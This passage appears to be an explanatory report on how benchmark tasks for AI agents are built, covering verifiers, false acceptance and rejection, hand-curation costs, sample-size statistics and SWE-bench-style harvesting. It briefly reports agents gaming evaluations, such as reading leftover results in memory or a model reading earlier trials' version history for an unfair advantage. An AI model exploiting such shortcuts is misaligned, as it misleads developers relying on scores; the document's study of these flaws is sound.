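# Hand-Curated and Automatically Generated Benchmark Tasks for AI Agents: Scale and the Reliability of Reference Answers

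## What an agent benchmark task contains and what makes its answer correct

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, so it can act as well as write. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are each marked pass or fail. Developers use them to compare models and track progress. Earlier benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with known answers. In an agent benchmark, the model must do work such as repairing a bug, setting up a server or changing a customer's order, and the builders must decide beforehand what counts as success.

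Writing and checking benchmark tasks by hand is slow. Models can generate them quickly in bulk, but the stored answers may be wrong. Comparing the two methods requires an exact definition of what a task contains and what makes its answer correct.

### The four parts of a task

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as an instruction, an environment with a fixed starting state, a reference solution and a verifier. The agent sees the instruction and works in the environment, but it never sees the reference solution or the verifier. The reference solution is a stored way of doing the task that the builders treat as correct, and the verifier is the program or model that decides whether an attempt passed.

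*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks, fifty of them set in a simulated airline whose database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A task in that setting might involve a customer who bought an economy ticket with travel insurance, has fallen ill and wants to cancel.

Part of the agent's instruction is a written policy. Under that policy, the agent may cancel any booking that was made within the last 24 hours, is in business class, or is for a flight the airline cancelled. It may cancel other economy and basic economy bookings only if the customer has insurance and is cancelling for a covered reason, which means health or weather. Before changing anything, the agent must describe the change and get an explicit yes from the customer. The customer's request comes from a second language model, which plays the customer from a script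 that the agent cannot read.

The environment consists of the database and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. The policy fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024 so that the 24-hour rule gives the same answer whenever the task is run. The cancellation tool does not check whether the customer qualifies, so it will cancel an ineligible booking without returning an error.

The reference solution here is a single call to the cancellation tool with the right reservation number. When the conversation ends, the verifier compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed to hear. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so the attempt passes only if both succeed.

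In a successful run, the agent asks for the customer's user ID, the reservation number and the reason, looks up the reservation, finds the insurance, describes the cancellation, gets the customer's confirmation and calls the cancellation tool. An agent that looked up the customer's profile first, or took twice as many messages, would also pass, because the database would end up the same. An agent that refused because the ticket was economy would fail, because the reservation would still be in the database.

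### Validity, false rejection and false acceptance

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing a set of programming tasks, sets the standard that every attempt that satisfies a task's instruction should pass and every other attempt should fail. A verifier can make two kinds of error: a false rejection, when it fails a correct attempt, and a false acceptance, when it passes a wrong or incomplete one.

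Both kinds of error occur among the airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found a task whose reference solution cancels reservations that meet none of the policy's conditions for cancelling, so an agent that follows the policy fails. The opposite error occurs when an agent skips the customer's confirmation. The agent has broken a rule, but it passes because the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass in τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

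One mistake in calculating a reference answer can make a benchmark reject correct answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark of tax calculations. On line 22 of the form, the taxpayer subtracts one figure from another and enters zero if the result is zero or less. The subtraction gave −1,090, and the program that calculated the reference answer carried the negative number forward instead of entering zero. The reference answer was therefore a refund of 387, while the written rule leads to a tax bill of 703, so any model that filled in the form correctly was marked wrong.

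Builders notice more easily when a verifier rejects correct work than when it accepts wrong work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark of software revival by coding agents, records 28 verifier defects. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work, and in all but one case the builders had at first blamed the model. In one of the two false acceptances, a program got full marks on a fluid-dynamics task by evaluating formulas printed in the specification, without simulating anything. A false rejection leaves a failure that somebody may investigate, but a pass attracts less suspicion, so this count could well understate the false acceptances.

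Writers use the more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), a false negative is a failed test that the oracle reports as passed, while in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* it is correct work that the verifier rejects. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *VerifierBench*, avoid this ambiguity.

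### Task validity and outcome validity

Even if a verifier judges every attempt correctly, the task may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of validity in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is meant for people who build or use such benchmarks. Outcome validity holds when an attempt passes if and only if it succeeded at the task. Task validity holds when an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to measure. A score supports a claim about ability only if both hold. Dan and colleagues' standard concerns outcome validity, although they apply the word "valid" to the task as a whole.

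Task validity fails when an agent can pass a task by a shortcut or when the task is impossible. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, so an agent could produce correct output without skill by reading outside its own area of memory. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, limits on the rate of requests prevented agents from completing tasks regardless of their ability. In the airline tasks, some customers want things that the policy rules out, so the correct final database is the unchanged one, and an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 percent of the tasks. Those passes could fairly be called false acceptances, since the customers never got an answer, but Zhu and colleagues count them against task validity because the agent needed no knowledge of ticket rules.

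### Why agent tasks are harder to key than multiple-choice questions

The writer of a multiple-choice question lists every possible response and marks one as correct, so the model's answer is a single letter, whatever its reasoning. Nobody can list every possible response to an agent task. Yin and colleagues point out that an agent needs only one valid solution, while a verifier has to accept all valid solutions and reject the rest.

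In one study, models wrote verifiers for 222 tasks, and the researchers ran these on hidden attempts, some correct and some wrong. For a booking-cancellation task, one verifier required the raw text of the agent's tool calls to be in JSON, a data format, and rejected all seven correct attempts. Another verifier for the same task accepted all seven. Both rejected all twenty wrong attempts, so testing them only on wrong attempts would have shown no difference.

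Agents can reach a goal by many routes, so Yao and colleagues ignored the route and narrowed the goal until only one final database was possible. If the script left out the customer's preferred payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose differently from run to run, so they kept running a model on each task and rewriting the script until they saw no ambiguity. This works only where the policy has a single reading. Part of the airline policy allows compensation for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Agents tended to treat the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the payment, while the stored answers granted it. On one such task, Cao counted no successes in twelve runs by three models. Both readings are defensible, so the correct result is unsettled and the stored answer records one annotator's choice. Anthropic's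 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a related case from τ²-bench, in which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy for a flight-booking problem and failed the task as written, although its solution served the customer better.

The environment also changes, unlike the page of a multiple-choice test. Each action alters the state in which the agent takes the next one, so an early mistake can spoil later steps that were otherwise sound. Traces of one attempt can also affect another. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left over from previous trials. If a task depends on live web pages, a correct answer can become wrong when those pages change, even if the benchmark stays the same. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend clearing all old data between tasks and freezing the environment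 at the benchmark's release.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas*, a system in which a model writes verifiers for existing tasks, that a verifier can judge only what an attempt leaves behind. An agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything, and only the database shows whether it did. Their rule is to rely on the database wherever it can settle the question. But the database cannot show whether the customer agreed before the cancellation, so the verifier also needs the messages. On τ²-bench, their verifiers receive the messages and the state of the database before and after the attempt. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, they receive only the final state of the files, which may not show whether the agent followed rules about how to do the work.

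### The test oracle problem

Software engineers have worked on the same difficulty for decades and call it the test oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly, and reliable ones are hard to obtain. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". To judge that answer, the tester has to know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs nobody has the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

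Barr and colleagues formalise the two errors by comparing the oracle a tester actually has, *D*, with an ideal oracle, *G*, that is always right. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*) for every behaviour *a*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*) for every *a*, meaning that it accepts everything that is correct. A valid task needs a verifier that is both sound, so that it makes no false acceptances, and complete, so that it makes no false rejections. Barr and colleagues hold that an oracle cannot in general have both properties, and that nobody can know *G* outside trivial cases. Builders can therefore approach validity but never fully certify it. When no automated oracle is adequate, a person has to judge the behaviour as a last resort.

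Mughal and Bilal ask what someone could point to in defending a verdict. It might be a written specification, an independently built program, a person's criteria, or only what a model absorbed in training. Two checks can have identical code even though one encodes a written rule and the other a model's guess. Mughal and Bilal present this as an argument about how well a verdict can be defended, without measured error rates, and they accept that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

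### Who supplies the goal, the solution, the verifier and the approval

Every task needs someone or something to choose the goal, provide a solution and a verifier, and approve the result. Methods of producing tasks differ in who or what does this work. In a hand-curated task, people write or individually check the parts. A harvested task reuses work that people did for another purpose, such as a fix to a program. In semi-automated synthesis, models generate tasks while people choose the sources, set the rules or review the results. In a fully synthetic task, a model or program produces the instruction, the reference solution and the verifier.

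| Work | Goal | Solution | Verifier | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, airline tasks | People | People, editing actions copied from a model's runs | A database comparison against the people's annotation | People, after trial runs with a model |
| Dan and colleagues, programming tasks | Software issues, with a specification written by people | The developers' fix | Tests that came with the fix | Engineers, helped by automated audits |
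| Zhang and colleagues, verifiers for existing tasks | The existing benchmark | The existing benchmark, hidden from the model | A model | An automatic probe for crashes and obvious false acceptances |
| Huang and colleagues, command-line tasks | A model | The same model | The same model | A replay of the solution in a clean environment |

Actual projects seldom fit one label cleanly. The airline tasks count as hand-curated, yet GPT-4 wrote most of the code that filled the database. Dan and colleagues started from harvested fixes, used models to flag suspect tasks, and had engineers decide on each flag. When an engineer rewrote an instruction in response to a flag, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text. Huang and colleagues also describe TerminalWorld-Verified, a set of tasks built from recordings of real terminal sessions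 and then reviewed by people. They class it as human-curated, though it could also be called semi-automated.

Huang and colleagues' own tasks are near the synthetic end. A model explores real software, plans a goal, carries out the work, and then writes the solution and the checks. People set the rules for choosing the software and writing the checks, but no person has to approve each task. The model is told to write checks that fail on unfinished work, but acceptance depends only on the replay. A successful replay proves that at least one sequence of commands passes, but it doesn't show whether the model misunderstood a requirement, because the solution and the checks would share the mistake. A person could catch the mistake at any of the four points, by choosing the goal, correcting the solution, rewriting the verifier or rejecting the finished task.

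## Estimating how many tasks are needed and what they cost to write by hand

Hand-curating a benchmark, including those checks, takes roughly the hours per task multiplied by the number of tasks, plus any work the tasks share. Several teams have published their hours. The number of tasks needed depends on the smallest difference between agents that the benchmark has to detect.

### Work that tasks can share

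Writing a task by hand means choosing a goal, preparing the environment's data, working out a solution, writing the verifier, testing the task and having a second person review it. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how long most of these stages took for 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, such as deleting Amazon's cookies from a browser. Nine computer science students spent about 400 hours collecting goals from forums, tutorials and courses. Preparing the starting state took about one hour per task, and writing and testing the verifier took about two hours. Two students who had not written the task then tried to complete each one, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks.

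The 369 tasks shared a virtual machine and a library of code. They used only 134 evaluation functions, because the same function can check many tasks. For example, a function that compares two spreadsheets can take a different expected file each time. Starting states were harder to share, and the tasks used 302 of them.

In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting, experts built 33 "worlds" of about 165 files each and then wrote 8 to 20 tasks for each world, 480 in all. If an environment takes *E* hours to build, *k* tasks share it and each task needs *t* hours of its own, the time per task is *E*/*k* + *t* hours. Sharing the environment among more tasks reduces only *E*/*k*. Barber and Denain, who conducted interviews for the research group Epoch AI with people who build such environments commercially, cite a price of about $20,000 for a replica of a website.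 That adds $2,000 to the cost of each task if ten tasks use the replica, and $100 if two hundred do. Coding environments more often hold a single task, since preparing a copy of a program's files is fairly cheap.

Most of the work of writing a verifier stays in the second term, even when builders share code and use a model to help. The tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) ask for web research whose answers change over time, and each verifier is a tree with an average of 50 nodes. Its builders wrote a common toolkit and had a model draft each script, but people still corrected every script in two stages. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) used a similar process for tasks that end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The model's drafts always contained mistakes or missed steps. The person responsible for each verifier made a correct document by hand and debugged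 the script against it, a second person reviewed the script, and the team then ran it on agent-made documents to find remaining errors. An expert later checked 100 of the verifiers' individual judgments and agreed with 82 of them.

Trial runs require more labor as tasks get longer. A person typically finished an OSWorld task in under two minutes, so having two people attempt each one took little time. In its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the median task takes about 1.6 hours. Two people again complete every task, which takes more than three hours in total for a typical task, not counting time spent fixing faults.

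### Hours reported for hand-curated benchmarks

Two other projects give totals. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company with its own code host, file store and chat server, and wrote 175 office tasks for it. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) paid professional annotators to write instructions and record themselves carrying them out. AgentHorizon tests models that judge agents, so each item is a recording, but the annotators did much of the work needed to create an agent task.

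| Source | Items | Hours reported | Hours per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, Zhang and colleagues, desktop tasks | 369 | About 1,800 | 4.9 |
| *Mind2Web 2*, web research | 130 | At least 1,000 | At least 7.7 |
| Lù and colleagues, recordings | 850 | 6,077.5 | 7.15 |
| Gill and colleagues, documents and slides | 110 | No total given | About 9–18 |
| Xu and colleagues, office tasks | 175 | About 3,000 | 17.1 |

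Some tasks take far more work. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites over 40 hours of effort per task by the maintainers of the software projects used in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition.

An average can hide large differences between tasks. The OSWorld team spent 650 hours on 268 tasks that use one application (2.4 hours per task) and 750 hours on 101 tasks that use several (7.4 hours per task), then another 400 hours double-checking. TheAgentCompany's average of 17.1 hours per task is surprisingly high, because Xu and colleagues write that "some of the more complex tasks" took more than ten hours each. The total probably includes work on the simulated company that the tasks share, in which case adding a task would have taken less than 17 hours.

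Second-hand figures also need checking. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for generating desktop tasks, compares the system's costs with those of three hand-curated benchmarks. Its figure of 17 hours per task for TheAgentCompany agrees with the original. Its figure of 4.4 hours for OSWorld comes from dividing 1,800 hours by 412 tasks, but 43 of those are Windows versions of tasks already in the Ubuntu set. Without them, there are 369 tasks, at 4.9 hours each. Even that may understate the time needed to write an original task, because the OSWorld team took 84 of the 369 from other benchmarks.

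They assume two hours for τ-bench, based on 40 trial runs at three minutes each. This excludes designing the database and tools, and they call it a lower bound. They also assume wages of $2 to $25 an hour, which puts a task in TheAgentCompany at $34 to $425. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a task, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. Those prices are for training tasks and include the seller's management and profit, but they suggest that wages alone are a poor guide to a budget.

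AgentHorizon gives the most detailed account of review. Each recording took 4 hours to make, followed by 1.7 hours of first review, 0.25 hours to classify the mistakes and 1.2 hours of second review, so review made up 44 percent of the labour. The original estimate for the whole project was 1,960 hours, less than a third of the final total. Lù and colleagues attribute the overrun to extra review passes, but making the recordings alone took 3,400 hours, more than the entire estimate.

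The reviewers could confirm that the instructions were carried out correctly in only 523 of 850 recordings, even though professionals had made each recording to demonstrate them. The total time comes to 11.6 hours per confirmed performance, although the other recordings were still useful as examples of failure.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule. Twenty experts wrote 138 tasks, and a separate panel of four had to approve each one unanimously. A single objection sent a task back for revision and another vote. If each reviewer independently missed half of all defective tasks, only one defective task in sixteen would get past all four. But if each reviewer also objected to one sound task in ten, the panel would send back about a third of the sound tasks. Reviewers are unlikely to be independent, since a defect that one overlooks is often hard for the others to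 see, so the panel would probably let through more defective tasks than this estimate suggests.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

A benchmark score is an estimate, because another set of equally suitable tasks would give a slightly different score. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

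For an 80 percent score on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 72.2 to 87.8 percent. With 500 tasks, the interval narrows to 76.5 to 83.5 percent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks. At OSWorld's average time per task, writing 500 tasks would take about 2,400 hours. At 40 hours per task, it would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work.

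With 39 tasks, an 80 percent score has an uncertainty interval from about 67 to 93 percent. That many tasks is enough to distinguish an agent that scores 80 percent from one that scores 40, since the uncertainty on the difference is about 20 points, but far too few to distinguish 80 percent from 75, a gap of only two tasks.

This calculation treats the two agents as if they had attempted different tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, the comparison is more precise, because only the tasks that one passes and the other fails matter. If one agent passes 27 of the 39 tasks and the other passes 21, the first may have passed every task the second did, plus six more. Two equally good agents that differed on six tasks would produce a result this one-sided about 3 percent of the time (2 × ½⁶), which is below the usual 5 percent threshold. But the first agent would also lead by six if it alone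 passed nine tasks and the second alone passed three. Equally good agents that differed on twelve tasks would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time.

Detecting small differences requires much larger benchmarks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 80 and 75 percent, a builder needs about 1,100 tasks if the agents attempt separate sets. If the agents attempt the same set and their outcomes differ on 15 percent of the tasks, about 470 are enough.

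Sharing an environment between tasks saves labour, but more tasks are then needed for the same precision. Tasks that use the same files and software tend to pass or fail together, so each one adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tasks, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tasks in a group and *r* is the correlation between their results. APEX-Agents has an average of 14.5 tasks per world. If the correlation were just 0.05, its 480 tasks would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones. The correlation may well be higher in AgencyBench, which groups its 138 tasks into 32 scenarios where the result of one task affects the next.

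### Ranking agents with fewer tasks

Many people consult a benchmark only to learn which agent is better. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used published results from eight benchmarks to test whether a subset of tasks is enough to determine this. The agents combined more than 70 model configurations with 33 scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and memory.

Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, cannot distinguish between them. Under a standard model of test questions, the information a task provides about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of passing. This is 0.25 at a 50 percent pass rate, 0.21 at 30 or 70 percent, and less than 0.05 at 95 percent.

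The method removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks from the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks in the middle range. It cut Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 89 tasks to 39, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from all 89, where 1 means an identical order. Keeping only the hardest tasks gave an average correlation of 0.64 across the benchmarks.

A set of 39 tasks can rank 101 agents even though it cannot distinguish a score of 80 percent from 75. Rank correlation depends mostly on large gaps, so it stays high even if many neighbouring agents swap places. When the tasks were chosen without any results from the new agents' scaffold, the best selection methods still ordered about 90 percent of pairs correctly. The other 10 percent are probably mostly close pairs, which are often the ones that matter to a developer choosing between two leading models.

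"Right" here means only that the subset agrees with the full benchmark. Some agreement is guaranteed because the 39 tasks are part of the 89. The full benchmark is also imprecise, since a 50 percent score on 89 tasks is uncertain by about 10 points either way. On Terminal-Bench, random sets of 39 tasks did as well on average as the selected ones. Selection helped more on CoreBench Hard, where about 14 selected tasks reached a correlation of 0.90 and random sets averaged 0.78.

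Subsets were worse at predicting scores than at predicting rankings. The best methods explained 90 percent of the variation in full scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but only 65 percent when he held out every agent that used a particular scaffold. He recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced set, and using the full benchmark for claims about absolute ability or after agents become much more capable.

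The method reduces the cost of running a benchmark, which can be high. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates that a full run costs between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model. The most expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, cost an average of $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task, so leaving out the hardest tasks could save a larger share of the cost than their share of the tasks.

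The method saves much less of the work of writing tasks, because nobody knows which tasks will fall in the middle range until agents have attempted them. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must first run the full set. He could pick 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench only after all 89 had been written. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only 4 of 65 tasks fell in the range, too few for the method to work.

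Claiming that an agent completes a certain share of some kind of work requires many tasks, however well they are selected, and so does detecting a small improvement between two versions of a model. Reporting results by field requires enough tasks in each field. APEX-Agents has 160 per profession, so a 50 percent score in law is uncertain by nearly 8 points either way, even before allowing for the shared worlds. Estimating the rate of rare failures takes even more tasks. If an agent never deletes the wrong file in 39 tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7 percent. After 500 tasks without a failure, the upper limit is 0.6 percent.

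### Experts, coverage and saturation

Quality control, as well as money, limits the size of a hand-curated benchmark. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or buy training environments, who named quality control as the main obstacle to growth. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. A researcher said it was difficult to find supervisors, keep contractors motivated and make sure they weren't having a language model write the tasks. The interviewees mostly work on training data, which may require more tasks than a benchmark does. One employee estimated that training data brings in 10 to 20 times as many requests as benchmarks.

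Benchmark teams have often relied on a small group to write their tasks. Gill and colleagues found that they had to explain and demonstrate task writing in person, so they wrote all 110 tasks themselves. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90 percent of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. That team also interviewed practitioners, and the interviews yielded good tasks but were expensive to scale. Questionnaires were cheaper, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions, so the team kept few of their tasks.

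A small team tends to write tasks about work it knows. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for favouring the concerns of computer science academics, and they tried to choose jobs more systematically. They searched a US government database of occupations for jobs with many workers and high pay, then excluded physical work. This led them to choose a software company as the setting, where they could include managers and finance staff as well as programmers.

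Within the company, however, they drew many of the tasks from their own experience and from brainstorming with language models, and they concede that the results may differ from real office work. They also favoured tasks with clear success criteria, because a program had to check them, and so left out work such as thinking up a new product. Writing more tasks in the same way would narrow the statistical interval without correcting either bias.

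Hand-curated tasks can also go out of date quickly as models improve. On the original OSWorld tasks, the best model passed 12 percent in April 2024, and people unfamiliar with the software passed about 72 percent. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83.5 percent of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, which leaves only about one task in six on which a better model could show improvement. The same model completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but that benchmark required writing workflows that take a person about 48 times as long to complete as the older tasks.

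## Collecting tasks from work people have already done

Programmers leave records of the bugs that users reported, the code before and after each fix, and often the tests that confirmed the fix. Benchmark builders can turn these records into harvested tasks without inventing a goal, working out a solution or writing a verifier, which saves most of the time that hand-curated tasks take. But the bug reports, fixes and tests were not written for a benchmark, and they do not always match one another.

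### How SWE-bench turns a repair into a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later projects follow. It used GitHub, a website where programmers store each project's code and the history of its changes in a repository. Users open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

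The team collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular repositories of Python code. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, its text linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates, which they processed in five steps:

1. Take the text of the issue as the instruction.
2. Restore the code to its state just before the pull request.
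3. Split the pull request in two. The changes to test files supply the verifier, and the other changes become the reference solution.
4. Install the old code, add the new tests and run them.
5. Apply the reference solution and run the same tests again.

A candidate became a task only if at least one test failed in step 4 and passed in step 5. Many dropped out because the code would not install or run. More than a third of the 2,294 remaining tasks came from the web framework Django.

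To succeed, an attempt must pass every test that the reference solution fixed, without breaking any test that passed both before and after that solution was applied. The median task has one test that the reference solution fixed and 51 that check whether existing behavior still works, so whether the agent is counted as having resolved the issue usually depends on one test.

In the two runs, the verifier fails the unrepaired code and passes the merged version. This proves that the task has a solution that passes in that environment, and the maintainers' approval is some evidence that the merged change is correct. Neither run tests any other solution, so the verifier could still reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones.

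Incorrect repairs sometimes pass SWE-bench's tests. *BenchMeUp* (2026), which describes a system for building software benchmarks from written specifications, cites studies that found weak tests in SWE-bench, as well as accepted repairs that fail the developers' own tests. This can happen because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so an agent may break something that other files test. Agents could also pass by copying a fix instead of working one out. Dan and colleagues note that some issues already contained the solution, and that the packaged environments originally included later versions of the code, which contained the fix.

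### Rebuilding old software automatically

For a long time, getting old code to run was the slowest part of the work. A project from 2019 may work only with library versions from 2019, but installers fetch the newest versions by default. Jimenez and colleagues worked out the right Python version, libraries and commands by hand for each release of each project. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) cites over 200 hours of such work for SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories. That averages only about five minutes per task but 18 hours per repository, which explains why the early benchmarks drew on so few projects.

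Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev's *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (ICML 2025) automates environment setup with a system called SetUpAgent. A language model reads the project's documentation and configuration files and extracts the commands for installing and testing it. SetUpAgent runs these commands in a clean container, an isolated environment with its own software, and blocks any package version released after the issue appeared. When a command fails, the model reads the error message and proposes a correction, for up to four rounds. SetUpAgent accepts the result if the model judges that the tests ran properly and at least 95 percent of them pass. The threshold allows for tests that were already failing in the original project, though it could also let through a slightly wrong environment.

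SetUpAgent takes about 30 seconds to try to set up a repository, and most attempts fail. Starting from the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages, Vergopoulos and colleagues found 2,377 repositories with a suitable pull request, and SetUpAgent got 514 of them running. They used these to build SWEE-Bench, which has 885 tasks. In another collection, SetUpAgent set up 44 repositories with rounds of correction and 11 without.

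*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used a cheaper method on far more code. A model read a project's files, wrote up to three sets of installation instructions, and revised them from error logs without exploring the container. The instructions worked for at least one task in 31 percent of repositories. For SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues instead used an agent called RepoLaunch, which works inside the container while a second agent checks the result. Both projects have since expanded to languages other than Python. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 programming languages, and the *RepoLaunch* paper (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks in other languages and 60 tasks specific to Windows.

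| Source | Starting pool | Tasks | Repositories | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jimenez and colleagues, SWE-bench | 93,139 pull requests | 2,294 | 12 | Built the environments |
| Vergopoulos and colleagues, SWEE-Bench | 8,000 packages | 885 | 366 | No check of each task |
| Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-rebench | About 450,000 pull requests | 21,336 | 3,468 | No check of each task |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench-Live | 8,577 repositories | 1,319 | 93 | No check of each task |
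| Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-rebench V2 | 29.5 million pull requests | 32,079 | 3,617 | No check of each task |
| Li and colleagues, multi-language tasks | 4,800 issues | 612 | 303 | Checked 100 builds |

SWE-rebench V2 kept about one pull request in 900, mostly because few were suitable. Of the 29.5 million pull requests, only 8.6 million included tests, and only about 806,000 of those were also linked to an issue. The next big loss came at installation, where only about one repository in five ran after a single attempt. More attempts would have helped, since on 103 tasks for which people had already written working instructions, the best agent succeeded 27 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with ten. The team chose a single attempt because it produced more tasks for the money. Model fees for setting up all 21,692 repositories were about $1,900, or six cents per finished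 task, although testing the candidates also took 26,400 machine-hours.

In the newest version of RepoLaunch, installation is no longer the main obstacle. A model rejected 2,942 of the 4,800 issues as unreliable descriptions. Of the rest, only 485 failed because the system could not build the software and extract its test results, and another 761 had no test that the merged change turned from failing to passing. Model fees were about $1.70 per launch, or roughly $5 for each of the 612 finished tasks. People checked 100 builds that the agent had approved and found two incomplete, both of which a later stage of the system had caught. This is good evidence that the environments work, but the check did not cover whether the tests fit the issue.

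Automation has made the collections more varied. The median SWEE-Bench repository has 365 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, compared with 16,000 in SWE-bench. The average reference solution changes 170 lines in SWEE-Bench and 41 in SWE-bench. SWE-bench contains only libraries, which are code for other programs to use, so Vergopoulos and colleagues also built SWA-Bench from applications. An agent running GPT-4o solved 16.6 percent of the SWE-bench tasks they tested it on and 10.2 percent of those in SWA-Bench.

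These collections still leave out some kinds of software. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five projects that SetUpAgent could not install and found that three could be tested only by running their own containers, which SetUpAgent does not support. SWE-rebench V2 also excludes systems that need several services or an external database. Every project in these collections has maintainers who write tests, so the tasks provide little evidence of how agents perform on code without tests.

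### Tests written to confirm one change

Programmers know the design of a change when they write its tests, and reviewers can read the tests alongside the new code. The person who opened the issue usually wrote it before the design existed, so the tests may depend on decisions that aren't in the issue. The agent sees only the issue and the old code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faulty tests. Narrow tests require one particular implementation, and wide tests check for behaviour that the instruction did not specify.

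OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the code. A user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter `a` marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that function by name. An agent could produce the right diagram using a function with a different name, but the import would then fail, the tests in that file would not run, and the verifier would reject the attempt.

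Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude any task whose tests use names that first appear in the solution, by searching the results of step 4 for the errors that missing names cause. The unrepaired Pylint code should have produced such an error, yet the task stayed in the benchmark.

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. For instance, it does not return 0 for *a* = 17², *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, even though 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0.

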